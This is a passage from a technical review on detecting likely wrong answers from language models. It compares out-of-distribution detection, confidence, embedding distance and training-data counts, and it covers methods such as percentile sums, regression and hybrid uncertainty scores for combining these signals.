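The preference increased with the imbalance in all nine runs. Every run began from the same starting model, and only the mix of sentences changed within each series, so we can conclude that seeing an association more often caused the models to favour the person it pointed to. The size of the effect varied greatly. For Ministral, the difference of 0.564 means that the ratio of the wrong name's typical token probability to the right name's was about 1.8 times as high with one institution as with the other. For Llama, the ratio was only about 1.07 times as high.

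The experiment measured a shift in preference, so it does not show how many answers would change from right to wrong. It also used small models, invented people and further training of only the last four layers. Kandpal and colleagues provided more direct evidence that exposure affects accuracy by deleting relevant documents, although their experiment tested the effect of missing knowledge, not competing associations.

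Tong and colleagues also looked for such associations in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about real scientists. They blanked out individual phrases, such as the name of an award, and measured how much the model's preference between the two candidates shifted. The average shift was 0.45 for questions the model had got wrong and 0.50 for those it had got right, so strong associations influenced both kinds of answer.

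The direction of the associations was more informative than their strength. In wrong answers, 19.3% of phrase pairs were strongly associated with opposite candidates, compared with 13.7% in right answers. For 91 wrong answers with such a conflict, Tong and colleagues blanked out the phrase that favoured the wrong candidate and had the model answer again several times. The share of right answers rose from 37.9% to 52.4%, while blanking out an unrelated phrase left it at 38.0%. This is causal evidence that the phrases influenced the answers, but it does not show how the model came to associate them with one candidate.

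An abstention system could not easily use these associations as a frequency prior. It would have to compare how strongly the question's wording is linked to the right answer and to its closest rival, without knowing which of the two is right. For an open-ended question, it would also have to find the rival first.

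## Why an unfamiliar input and a wrong answer are different things

### Four cases

An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the model's answer can be right or wrong. One experiment gives rough numbers for all four combinations. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained BERT, an early language model, to pick out answers from Wikipedia passages. They tested it on equal mixtures of new questions from the same dataset, SQuAD, and questions from one of five other datasets. BERT got 81% of the SQuAD questions right, but only 39% of the others on average. Suppose a rule recognizes the other questions perfectly and rejects them all. This is what happens to 100 questions:

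| Case | Example | Questions | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and right | BERT picks the right name from a Wikipedia passage | 40 | A right answer goes out |
| Familiar and wrong | BERT picks the wrong name from a Wikipedia passage | 10 | An error gets through |
| Unfamiliar and right | The text has "said bye bye" for "banned", but BERT still finds the answer | 19 | Coverage falls for no benefit |
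| Unfamiliar and wrong | A quiz clue comes with search-engine snippets, and BERT picks the wrong name | 31 | The rule stops an error |

The rule cuts the risk from 40% to 19%, but it halves coverage and discards about a third of the right answers. The true error rates are somewhat lower, because the scoring counted an answer as correct only if it matched a reference exactly. In one sample of 100 confident errors, 62 were valid alternatives or differed slightly from the reference in which words they included.

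Guérin and colleagues found that a score's success at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images was a poor guide to choosing a score for catching errors. They compared six scores in 54 tests, and the scores ranked differently on the two tasks. The score that caught the largest share of errors did not catch the largest share of OOD images.

### Why new inputs can look familiar

A more basic objection is that the usual scores do not reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither embedding distance nor output probability measures whether an input came from a different distribution. Embedding distance measures whether the input's representation is unusual, and output probability measures whether the model is unsure which label to choose.

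A wrong answer can come from an input whose embedding looks familiar, because a model keeps only the features its task needs. A model trained to tell trucks from cars does not need to learn what a dog looks like, so it may embed a dog among the trucks. Li and colleagues trained a small network to recognize planes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the embeddings largely overlapped with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

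To see how much information larger networks retain, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled embeddings of both familiar and new images, which no real detector has. On pictures of objects outside the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection, the oracle's AUROC was still more than 0.05 short of perfect, even with embeddings from a very large model trained on internet-scale data. The researchers call this shortfall irreducible for any method that uses the embeddings. That claim is too strong, because a distance score can sometimes separate groups that differ only in spread, which a linear classifier cannot do.

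Fine-tuning causes a similar loss in language models. In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) computed Mahalanobis distance from RoBERTa's embeddings before and after fine-tuning. The average AUROC fell from 0.933 to 0.723 for texts from a different source but with the same categories, but rose from 0.742 to 0.885 for texts from new categories. As the model learned to classify short film reviews, its embeddings carried less and less information about sentence length, which alone would have largely separated those reviews (19 tokens on average) from the unfamiliar ones (230 tokens on average).

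### Directions that reveal one shift but not another

A detector can miss an unfamiliar input even when the embeddings contain the information needed to recognize it. Suppose familiar embeddings have $d$ independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and new inputs differ only in having a mean of 3 in one coordinate. Mahalanobis distance computed from that coordinate alone has an AUROC of 0.97. When it is computed from all coordinates with $d = 100$, the AUROC drops to about 0.67, because random variation in the other 99 obscures the difference.

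Li and colleagues measured this effect in four image classifiers by using the new images to choose which directions the detector kept. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of new images made detection worse on two others, so an operator who does not know what kind of shift to expect cannot choose them in advance.

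The same problem affects density models, which estimate the probability density $p(x)$ of familiar inputs. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an input is new depends on the ratio

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{new})}{p(x)},$$

and $p(x)$ supplies only half of it. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and new ones a curve centred on 2, both with variance 1. Scoring inputs by the true density of the familiar data gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left of both groups, gives 0.92, because it ranks larger values as more suspect.

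Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, agree with much of this criticism but argue that a system must still model $p(x)$, because uncertainty about the answer does not show whether the input is valid. Relative Mahalanobis distance partly addresses both concerns, since its background dataset represents the new inputs in the ratio above. Li and colleagues found little or no benefit from a relative distance on their better image models, but their version used only familiar data, so the result does not directly apply to the version that Ren and colleagues fitted to web text.

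### Uncertainty that shrinks with more familiar data

Li and colleagues also object to using epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs, because it shrinks as familiar data accumulates, even though those inputs remain just as unfamiliar. With unlimited familiar data, there would be no uncertainty about the model's weights and so no epistemic uncertainty about any input. They tested a Laplace approximation on a three-category image classifier. As the training set grew, detection worsened toward the level of an ordinary model with fixed weights.

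A simple case shows what this argument does and does not establish. In Bayesian linear regression on embeddings with mean zero and unit noise, the epistemic variance after $n$ training examples is approximately

$$\frac{z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z}{n} = \frac{\text{MD}(z)}{n}.$$

Epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero for every input, but at the same rate, so the ranking of inputs does not change. However, its contribution disappears from scores that also include other uncertainty, such as the highest averaged probability that Li and colleagues used. Their argument is therefore stronger against total uncertainty than against epistemic uncertainty used alone.

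Disagreement among $M$ models also cannot exceed $\log M$, or 2.3 bits for five models, however strange the input, as Aldomà and colleagues note. They trained five image classifiers on everyday objects, then showed them a mix of such objects and photographs of house numbers. Disagreement was not systematically higher on the house numbers. Like adapters that agree on a wrong answer, the classifiers could all be confident about something they had never seen.

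Disagreement between runs also predicted errors poorly in Kamath and colleagues' experiment. They ran BERT 30 times with dropout and required 80% of the answers it gave to be right. The system could answer 24.5% of questions when it ranked answers by how much their probability varied between runs, compared with 57.5% when it ranked them by average probability.

### One test on language

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. The one language test by Li and colleagues used BART, a language model, trained on MultiNLI to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They tried to detect examples from SNLI, which uses image captions, and QNLI, which uses questions about Wikipedia. At a threshold that accepted 95% of MultiNLI examples, four scores also accepted 95.0% to 95.7% of SNLI examples (the false-positive rate), no better than a random score.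 For QNLI, the paper's text gives false-positive rates above 92%, but its detailed results range from 82.6% to 88.4%.

All four scores came from the model's output, so the test does not cover embedding distance. It also measures only detection, and accepting the captions may have been the right choice. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, trained a different model on MultiNLI and found it was 84.8% accurate on MultiNLI and 80.4% accurate on SNLI. If BART was similarly accurate, a detector that rejected every caption example would have rejected mostly right answers.

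An abstention system is meant to prevent errors, so uncertainty about the label is closer to the right thing to measure than the unfamiliarity of the input. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), which compares detectors on brain recordings, supports Li and colleagues on detection. It reports that only generative models, which learn what the recordings themselves look like, protect against unfamiliar recordings. It also reports that classifier scores flag uncertain predictions, even on familiar recordings, and that flagging those predictions prevented errors.

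A detector can also score poorly because the benchmark wrongly labels familiar inputs as OOD. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) describes a document test that treated memos as OOD although the model had trained on them. The detector's AUROC rose from 0.326 to 0.911 once memos were removed from training. This mistake would be hard to notice with a general-purpose model whose pretraining text is secret.

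### Changes of style and changes of meaning

How often unfamiliar inputs lead to errors depends on what has changed. Arora and colleagues distinguish non-semantic shifts, which change background features such as topic and style, from semantic shifts, which change features that help determine the right label. Moving from film reviews to book reviews mostly changes the background, since words such as "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise. A request for meal vouchers sent to a system that only books flights is a semantic shift.

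If the background $b$ and the semantic features $s$ are independent, and $b$ does not depend on the label $y$, then

$$p(x) = p(s)\,p(b), \qquad p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid s).$$

A change of style can therefore make a text improbable without affecting an ideal classifier's confidence. Arora and colleagues tested this using a classifier's confidence in its answer and the input's perplexity under a language model fine-tuned on familiar texts.

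The table shows their results for five changes of background. The last column gives the AUROC that a perfect OOD detector would have for predicting errors, calculated by applying the formula for such a detector to their accuracy figures and assuming equal numbers of familiar and new inputs.

| Training data | New inputs | Detection: perplexity | Detection: confidence | Accuracy: familiar | Accuracy: new | Errors: perfect detector |
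|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference) | SNLI | 0.812 | 0.451 | 75.1% | 82.0% | 0.45 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | Yelp (business reviews) | 0.987 | 0.575 | 93.8% | 94.4% | 0.49 |
| MultiNLI | SNLI | 0.757 | 0.561 | 84.8% | 80.4% | 0.54 |
| SNLI | RTE | 0.946 | 0.787 | 90.1% | 67.5% | 0.67 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 0.989 | 0.859 | 98.2% | 88.9% | 0.69 |

Perplexity detects Yelp reviews almost perfectly, but rejecting them would not reduce the error rate, because the model, which was trained on film reviews, does slightly better on Yelp reviews than on film reviews. Confidence looks like a poor detector here because the model is confident about the Yelp reviews and usually right. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) found that some detectors do worse than chance on the same pair of datasets, and suggests that the Yelp reviews give the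 model more clues because they are longer.

Unfamiliarity becomes a useful warning when the two datasets are switched, because a model trained on Yelp makes errors on only 1.8% of Yelp reviews but 11.1% of film reviews. The difference between the datasets is the same in both directions, but how well the model generalizes across it depends on which dataset it was trained on.

A classifier is always wrong on inputs from new categories, so detecting one always avoids an error. Confidence detected these shifts better than perplexity, with AUROCs of 0.789 versus 0.602 on news categories and 0.888 versus 0.754 on Wikipedia categories. Unlike a classifier, a language model that writes free text has no fixed list of labels, so it may answer a question about a new category correctly.

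Small changes of meaning can be very hard to detect. When annotators edited film reviews just enough to reverse their verdict, perplexity detected the edited versions with an AUROC of 0.535 and confidence with 0.637. On inference examples that replaced a word with its antonym, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.045, which means its ranking was almost perfectly reversed. The two sentences in each example were so repetitive that the language model could predict them more easily than ordinary ones. Confidence was little better than chance on these examples, at 0.553.

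### Fewer errors under large shifts

A user who wants fewer wrong answers needs only a score that correlates with errors, even if that score is an imperfect OOD detector. The correlation may hold when inputs are very different from the training data, even if the score fails to detect subtle shifts.

Large shifts are often easy to detect without examples of them. Balachandran compared the best of three detectors with an oracle that had seen labelled examples. For a model trained on film reviews, the oracle's AUROC was only 0.015 to 0.067 higher on news articles, newsgroup posts and inference examples. It was 0.287 higher for a newsgroup classifier given posts about Mac hardware, which came from an unseen but related group. These are individual cases, and Balachandran retracted an earlier claim that the gap grows steadily as new data gets closer to the familiar data.

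Large shifts can also cause many errors. BERT's accuracy fell from 81% on SQuAD to 48% on TriviaQA and 18% on SearchQA, the dataset of quiz clues. If each of these two datasets were mixed equally with SQuAD, a perfect OOD detector would predict errors with an AUROC of 0.68 for TriviaQA and 0.81 for SearchQA. These figures come from a small model trained for one dataset. A current general-purpose model has probably seen text similar to all three, so its accuracy may vary less between them.

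Detectors can miss a shift that greatly reduces a model's accuracy. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models that classify programs in *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*. When the syntax of the programs changed, accuracy fell by 12.6% to 15.7%, but every detector's AUROC was below 0.59. Across their tests, the embeddings of familiar and new code were less closely aligned where performance had dropped (0.940) than elsewhere (0.982). An operator could use such a measure to detect a change across a batch of inputs, but not to decide which answers to withhold.

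Kamath and colleagues directly compared detecting unfamiliar questions with predicting errors. They trained two random forests on the same examples, using the same features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. One learned to recognize questions from outside SQuAD, and the other learned to recognize wrong answers. The training examples included questions from one other dataset, and the test used a different one. The table shows how many questions each could answer at a required level of accuracy, averaged over 20 combinations of datasets:

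| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance that the question is unfamiliar | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| BERT's highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Predicted chance that the answer is wrong | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Best possible | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Better detection of unfamiliar questions would not have closed the gap. A perfect detector that ordered questions at random within the SQuAD and unfamiliar groups would answer only about 51% of them at 80% accuracy, because it would not separate right answers from wrong ones within either group. Sequence distances have near-zero PRR on single benchmarks for a similar reason, since the familiarity of a question does not show whether the model's answer is right.

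Familiarity can still provide information that the model's confidence doesn't. When BERT gave an answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions but only 45% of the time on the other questions. A single confidence threshold treats these answers alike, although the answers to unfamiliar questions are almost three times as likely to be wrong.

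## Combining the signals into one score

A confidence score and a familiarity score can each catch errors that the other misses, and there is a theoretical reason to use both. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) builds on Chow's result that, at a given coverage, a system makes the fewest errors by answering the questions with the lowest total (aleatoric plus epistemic) uncertainty. Ranking by epistemic uncertainty alone instead minimizes the extra errors a model makes compared with the best possible predictor. Real signals estimate these quantities imperfectly and on different scales, so a system can't simply add them up.

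### Adding percentile ranks

Ren and colleagues put perplexity and distance on a common scale by replacing each score with its percentile rank,

$$\text{PR}(x) = 100 \cdot \frac{R(x)}{N},$$

where $R(x)$ is the score's position in a list of $N$, counting from the least suspect. The combined score is the sum of the two percentile ranks, and computing it takes no graded answers. Here it is for five invented answers:

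| Answer | Perplexity | Distance (RMD) | Perplexity rank | Distance rank | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −60 | 80 | 20 | 100 | right |
| B | 1.3 | 10 | 40 | 80 | 120 | right |
| C | 1.1 | −20 | 20 | 60 | 80 | right |
| D | 1.6 | 300 | 60 | 100 | 160 | wrong |
| E | 4.0 | −45 | 100 | 40 | 140 | wrong |

Suppose the system withholds two answers. Using perplexity, it withholds E and A and misses the error in D. Using distance, it withholds D and B and misses the error in E. Using the sum, it withholds D and E, the two wrong answers. Adding the raw numbers would have ranked the answers in the same order as distance alone, because the distances vary much more than the perplexities.

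Ranks discard information about size, so D would get the same score if its distance were 30 instead of 300. Ranks also depend on the comparison list, so a live system should rank each new answer against a stored list of earlier scores. If it ranked a batch of entirely unfamiliar questions against one another, some would get low percentiles and look safe.

Equal weights cause trouble when one signal is much better than the other. Suppose two scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and are independent among right answers and among wrong ones. If wrong answers average $d_1$ higher on one score and $d_2$ higher on the other, the sum separates the two groups by

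$$\frac{d_1 + d_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

standard deviations. With $d_1 = 1$, the first score alone has an AUROC of 0.76. Adding an equally good second score raises this to 0.84, but adding a useless one lowers it to 0.69. The second score needs an AUROC of about 0.62 by itself before the sum is any better than the first score. Percentile ranks are not bell-shaped, but a weak signal dilutes a strong one in much the same way.

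### Fitting a combiner to graded answers

With graded answers, a system can learn the weights instead:

1. The model answers a set of questions, and a person or an automatic check grades the answers.
2. The system computes every signal for every answer.
3. A regression or small classifier learns to predict the grade from the signals.
4. For a new answer, the predicted chance of error, or predicted quality with its sign reversed, is the combined score.

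Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive the ideal rule for classifiers from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on choosing between two hypotheses. Applied to a list of signals $s = (s_1, \dots, s_k)$, the lemma says to rank answers by the ratio $p(s \mid \text{wrong})/p(s \mid \text{right})$. A frequency prior fits in naturally. If $r$ is the error rate estimated before the model answers, and the signals are independent among right answers and among wrong ones, the odds of an error are

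$$\frac{r}{1-r} \times \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{p(s_j \mid \text{wrong})}{p(s_j \mid \text{right})} .$$

An answer in a category with an estimated error rate of 1/7 has odds of 1 to 6 of being wrong. If its distance is three times as common among wrong answers as among right ones, the odds become 3 to 6, a risk of 33%. If its level of adapter disagreement is also three times as common among wrong answers, multiplying the odds again gives 9 to 6, a risk of 60%. But if disagreement only repeats the information in the distance, the risk is still 33%. A regression fitted to both signals at once can learn to discount this overlap, but multiplying separate estimates cannot.

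*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) tested learned combinations of uncertainty scores on four language models and nine datasets. It recommends using these combinations by default wherever labelled answers exist, because finding the best single score requires the same labels. For individual claims in long texts, logistic regression and a weighted average worked best. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, tended to overfit and could get worse with more training data. The best combination in each setting had a calibration error below 0.06.

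### Switching between signals by region

Hybrid uncertainty quantification (HUQ) uses different signals for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues developed it in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (2023) for tasks such as detecting toxic comments, where many errors occur on familiar but ambiguous texts.

Let $U_d(x)$ be a distance score and $U_p(x)$ an uncertainty score based on the model's output probabilities. $R(u, D)$ is the rank of a score $u$ in a stored dataset $D$, and $D_{\text{fam}}$ is the familiar part of that dataset, where $U_d \le \delta_{\min}$. The combined score is

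$$U_{\text{HUQ}}(x) = \begin{cases} R(U_p(x), D_{\text{fam}}) & \text{if } U_d(x) \le \delta_{\min} \text{ and } U_p(x) \le \delta_{\max} \\ R(U_p(x), D) & \text{if } U_d(x) \le \delta_{\min} \text{ and } U_p(x) > \delta_{\max} \\ (1-\alpha)\,R(U_d(x), D) + \alpha\, R(U_p(x), D) & \text{if } U_d(x) > \delta_{\min} \end{cases}$$

Suppose $D$ holds 1,000 texts, 200 of them familiar, and $\alpha$ is 0.5:

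| New text | Score |
|---|---|
| Familiar, 150th of the 200 familiar texts in uncertainty | 150 |
| Familiar but ambiguous, 960th of all 1,000 in uncertainty | 960 |
| Unfamiliar, 900th in distance and 300th in uncertainty | 600 |

Ordinary familiar texts get low scores because the system ranks them only against one another. The third case keeps some weight on the model's confidence because models can generalize to unfamiliar texts. If $\delta_{\min}$ is so low that no text counts as familiar, only the third case applies, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ it ranks texts in the same order as the percentile sum.

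The score jumps at $\delta_{\max}$, so the settings matter. If that threshold falls at the 950th text, a familiar text just below it scores at most 200, while one just above it scores about 950. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues tried 165 combinations of settings (11 values of $\alpha$, five of $\delta_{\min}$ and three of $\delta_{\max}$) on a fifth of the training data and kept the one with the smallest area under the risk–coverage curve.

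They tested HUQ with two small language models, BERT and ELECTRA, on eight sets of comments, reviews and newsgroup posts. With Mahalanobis distance as $U_d$, HUQ beat both of its components on six of the eight sets for each model. On newsgroup posts with ELECTRA, the risk–coverage area (lower is better), which they report as a sum over all coverage levels, was 383 for HUQ, 433 for output probability and 436 for distance. Other wins were negligible, such as 896.3 against 896.7 on tweets with BERT, where results varied by more than 10 between training runs. HUQ added less than 5% to the running time, while an ensemble of models added 400%.

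HUQ helped least where the test texts differed most from the training texts. On the two sets with the largest differences, the hybrid gained little with ELECTRA because the density score used in that analysis did much worse than output probability. The areas were 4,711 against 3,529 on Amazon reviews and 171 against 112 on toxic comments (lower is better). These results do not fit the explanation suggested by Vazhentsev and colleagues, that most errors on such texts come from unfamiliar inputs, which a distance-type score already handles well on its own.

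### Combined scores for summaries and translations

Ren and colleagues tried both the percentile sum and a linear regression on their BBC-trained summarizer. They fitted the regression to a random 10% of the data, using word overlap with human-written summaries as the measure of quality. These are the rank correlations with human ratings:

| Score | BBC | CNN/Daily Mail | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues | All four pooled |
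|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Output RMD | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Sum: perplexity and input RMD | 0.186 | 0.134 | 0.082 | 0.109 | 0.358 |
| Sum: perplexity and output RMD | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |
| Sum: perplexity and output classifier | 0.347 | 0.086 | 0.114 | 0.052 | 0.330 |
| Regression: perplexity, input and output | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.422 |

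On BBC articles, the regression and the sums that use RMD do no better than perplexity. Input RMD is nearly unrelated to quality there, and adding it to perplexity lowers the correlation with quality from 0.256 to 0.186. The sum with the output classifier reaches 0.347, but with only 100 summaries the improvement could be chance. The same sum does worse than perplexity on CNN and Daily Mail articles.

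Combining helps most on those CNN and Daily Mail articles. The regression's correlation of 0.402 is more than twice that of either perplexity or output RMD. Two of the three summaries that the sum with output RMD ranked as most suspect were just the copyright notice. On Reddit stories and chat dialogues, where perplexity is weak, output RMD does better alone than combined with perplexity.

In the pooled data, the regression's advantage over perplexity is 0.122. Within the four sources, the regression's average correlation is 0.264, against 0.148 for perplexity, and pairs from the same source make up a quarter of all pairs. Better ranking within sources therefore accounts for about 0.03 of the advantage. The other three-quarters of the advantage comes from comparing summaries from different sources, so the advantage would be smaller if most texts were of one kind.

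In translation, the pooled correlation with the BLEURT quality metric was 0.286 for perplexity, 0.361 for the sum with input RMD, and 0.352 for the regression. COMET, a separate model trained on human ratings of translations, reached 0.336. On held-out text from the training domain, the correlation rose only slightly, from 0.309 to 0.321. The sum lowered the correlation on two unfamiliar sets, from 0.222 to 0.161 on the Koran and from 0.225 to 0.154 on information-technology texts, because within those sets more distant sentences tended to have slightly better translations.

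Ren and colleagues also plotted the average quality of the released outputs against the abstention rate. The combined scores gave the highest quality at almost every rate on both tasks. On summaries, the percentile sum removed Reddit stories and chat dialogues first, and removed almost no news articles until it had withheld more than 30% of all outputs. The area under the curve was 0.458 for perplexity, 0.474 for output RMD and 0.481 for the regression.

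With a combined score, an operator also doesn't need to know the abstention rate in advance to choose a signal. In the translation curves, perplexity did better than distance until about 65% abstention, where distance overtook it. The percentile sum did at least as well as either at almost any rate, with an area of 0.647 against 0.627 for perplexity.

### Sequence probability with token-level distance

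In their 2025 tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, Vazhentsev and colleagues combined sequence probability with token-level distance in two ways. One adds sequence probability as an eleventh input to the regression on ten distance features. The other uses HUQ, with the output of the distance regression as $U_d$. The table gives PRRs, with quality measured by accuracy on MMLU and GSM8k and by AlignScore elsewhere:

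| Dataset | Llama: probability | Llama: regression | Llama: HUQ | Gemma: probability | Gemma: regression | Gemma: HUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.702 | 0.646 | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.750 |
| CoQA | 0.450 | 0.419 | 0.450 | 0.527 | 0.475 | 0.515 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.653 | 0.614 | 0.607 | 0.635 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.816 | 0.609 | 0.784 | 0.769 | 0.759 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.308 | 0.187 | 0.368 | 0.258 |
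| GSM8k | 0.380 | 0.642 | 0.592 | 0.425 | 0.669 | 0.526 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.575 | 0.506 | −0.071 | 0.528 | 0.496 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.048 | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.063 |

On MMLU, the regression's PRR with Llama is 0.816, twice that of sequence probability. But with Gemma, sequence probability already reaches 0.784, and both combinations do slightly worse. The gains on word problems, medical questions and TruthfulQA are more dependable because they appear with both models. On TriviaQA, the regression raises PRR by less than 0.02, so distance does little to help predict errors on short facts recalled from memory.

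The choice of distance can make the regression unstable. The versions in the table subtract a background distance. When Vazhentsev and colleagues used plain Mahalanobis distance instead, the regression scored 0.836 on MMLU with Llama but only 0.320 with Gemma, less than half the figure for sequence probability. On SciQ with Llama, it scored 0.178. In all three cases, the training and test questions came from the same dataset.

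HUQ added 5.3% to the model's running time, and the regression added 7.6%. Methods that sample and compare five answers added 315% to 700%. The need for graded answers is a larger drawback, but still a modest one, because on most datasets 200 to 500 graded answers gave results only slightly worse than 2,000 to 5,000 did.

Combining signals also improved the detection of false claims in long texts written by Mistral 7B. Adding token distance to the probability measure that allows for changes of meaning raised AUROC from 0.716 to 0.739 with a regression and to 0.750 with HUQ.

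### Testing a combiner on an unseen dataset

Vazhentsev and colleagues then tested whether these combinations work on a dataset that contributed no training examples. They trained each one on 400 answers from every dataset but one, and tested it on the one left out. These are the PRRs for Llama:

| Dataset left out | Quality measure | Sequence probability | Regression | HUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
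| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | ROUGE-L | 0.452 | 0.207 | 0.413 |
| SamSum | AlignScore | 0.218 | 0.314 | 0.229 |
| MedQUAD | ROUGE-L | 0.297 | 0.304 | 0.293 |
| MedQUAD | AlignScore | 0.356 | 0.304 | 0.355 |
| TruthfulQA | AlignScore | 0.277 | 0.122 | 0.283 |
| SciQ | AlignScore | 0.582 | 0.598 | 0.644 |
| MMLU | Accuracy | 0.405 | 0.681 | 0.770 |

On TruthfulQA, the regression scored 0.353 with training examples from the same dataset but only 0.122 without them, and the lower score was less than half that of sequence probability. The regression also did far worse than sequence probability on SamSum when quality was measured with ROUGE-L, but not when it was measured with AlignScore. The regression was trained to predict AlignScore in every case, so it may have learned something specific to that measure.

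HUQ held up better, but it mostly matched sequence probability on SamSum, MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, and gave a real improvement only on SciQ and MMLU. It was probably stable because it keeps the rank of sequence probability as a separate term, so a poor distance score can't completely override that rank. SAPLMA, the small network trained directly on embeddings, had PRRs of 0.009 on TruthfulQA and −0.097 on MMLU when those datasets were left out.

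A learned combiner can fail out of distribution because it is itself a model with a training set, namely the graded answers. Suppose a regression estimates risk as

$$0.3 + 0.5u - 0.01D,$$

where $u$ is one minus the sequence probability and $D$ is a distance. The weight on $D$ might be negative because, in the graded answers, long and careful solutions were both more distant and more often right. If $D$ ranges from 10 to 20 in training, it changes the estimate by at most 0.1. A new kind of question with $D = 80$ then gets an estimated risk of zero even when $u$ is 1, its highest possible value. A decision tree would avoid this particular error, because it treats any distance beyond its last dividing point alike, but it would also have no way to tell a distance of 80 from one of 20.

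The relation between signals and errors can also change while the signals stay within their usual range. At the same level of confidence, BERT was much less reliable on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. Distance could correct for this only if the combiner has learned to use it. If every graded answer comes from the home domain, where distance has almost no relation to quality, a regression gives distance a weight near zero. The combiner then makes little use of distance when unfamiliar questions arrive.

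Graded answers from several sources reduce this problem, as they did for the BERT error predictor. Leaving out one source at a time, as in the table above, is better than a random split for estimating how a combiner will handle new kinds of question, because a random split puts every source in both the training and test data.

### Adding counts to log-probability

Zhang and colleagues tested whether training-data counts improve a classifier that already has the average log-probability of the answer. They drew equal numbers of right and wrong answers, trained on 80% of them and measured accuracy on the rest, so guessing would score 0.5. The table gives averages over five random seeds for the 7-billion-parameter RedPajama model, with the standard deviation after each:

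| Dataset | Threshold on log-probability | Tree: log-probability | Tree: with counts | Neural network: log-probability | Neural network: with counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.762 ± 0.018 | 0.773 ± 0.026 | 0.781 ± 0.026 | 0.776 ± 0.023 | 0.781 ± 0.018 |
| NQ-Open | 0.642 ± 0.126 | 0.588 ± 0.076 | 0.727 ± 0.057 | 0.546 ± 0.111 | 0.588 ± 0.102 |
| CoQA | 0.697 ± 0.012 | 0.712 ± 0.012 | 0.728 ± 0.010 | 0.707 ± 0.013 | 0.704 ± 0.020 |

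Each tree applies at most three yes-or-no tests to an answer. Adding counts improves the tree's score by 0.139 on NQ-Open but by less than 0.02 on the other datasets. Part of the NQ-Open gain comes from a weak baseline, because the tree trained on log-probability alone did worse than a simple log-probability threshold, which scored 0.642. The gain over that threshold is 0.085, smaller than the threshold's standard deviation of 0.126. A spread this large suggests that each test set had only a few dozen questions.

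The improvement may not come from the counts alone, because the larger classifiers also received the log-probability of the question. It also did not carry over to the 3-billion-parameter model, whose answers Zhang and colleagues graded by word overlap. For that model, the additional inputs lowered the tree's accuracy on NQ-Open from 0.602 to 0.551, although they raised it on TriviaQA from 0.720 to 0.749.

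Some of the errors that the counts detect have little to do with rare knowledge. In one NQ-Open tree, a single branch isolated 57 wrong answers whose two-token sequences fell within a narrow frequency range. In the examples Zhang and colleagues show from this branch, the model had repeated the question marker from the prompt. A one-line check for malformed answers would catch these without an index of 1.3 trillion tokens. The trees were also unstable. When Zhang and colleagues retrained one 200 times on resampled data, only 6% of test answers got the same verdict every time, and none did when the tree used only log-probability.

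### An experiment with all three signals

No study appears to have combined embedding distance, ensemble disagreement and training-data frequency in one score for a language model, though some come close. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) compares mutual information, Mahalanobis distance and a rank-based hybrid for text classification. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) trains error predictors on internal representations, uncertainty scores and statistics about groups of sampled answers. One of the uncertainty scores is a form of mutual information, but it comes from prompting a single model repeatedly instead of comparing several trained versions.

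The missing experiment would need an open model with a public training corpus, so that researchers could count how often each subject appears in the text the model learned from. They would train several adapters but grade one fixed set of answers from one model. Otherwise, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* points out for uncertainty methods in general, a method can change the predictions as well as the score, and better answers could be mistaken for better error detection.

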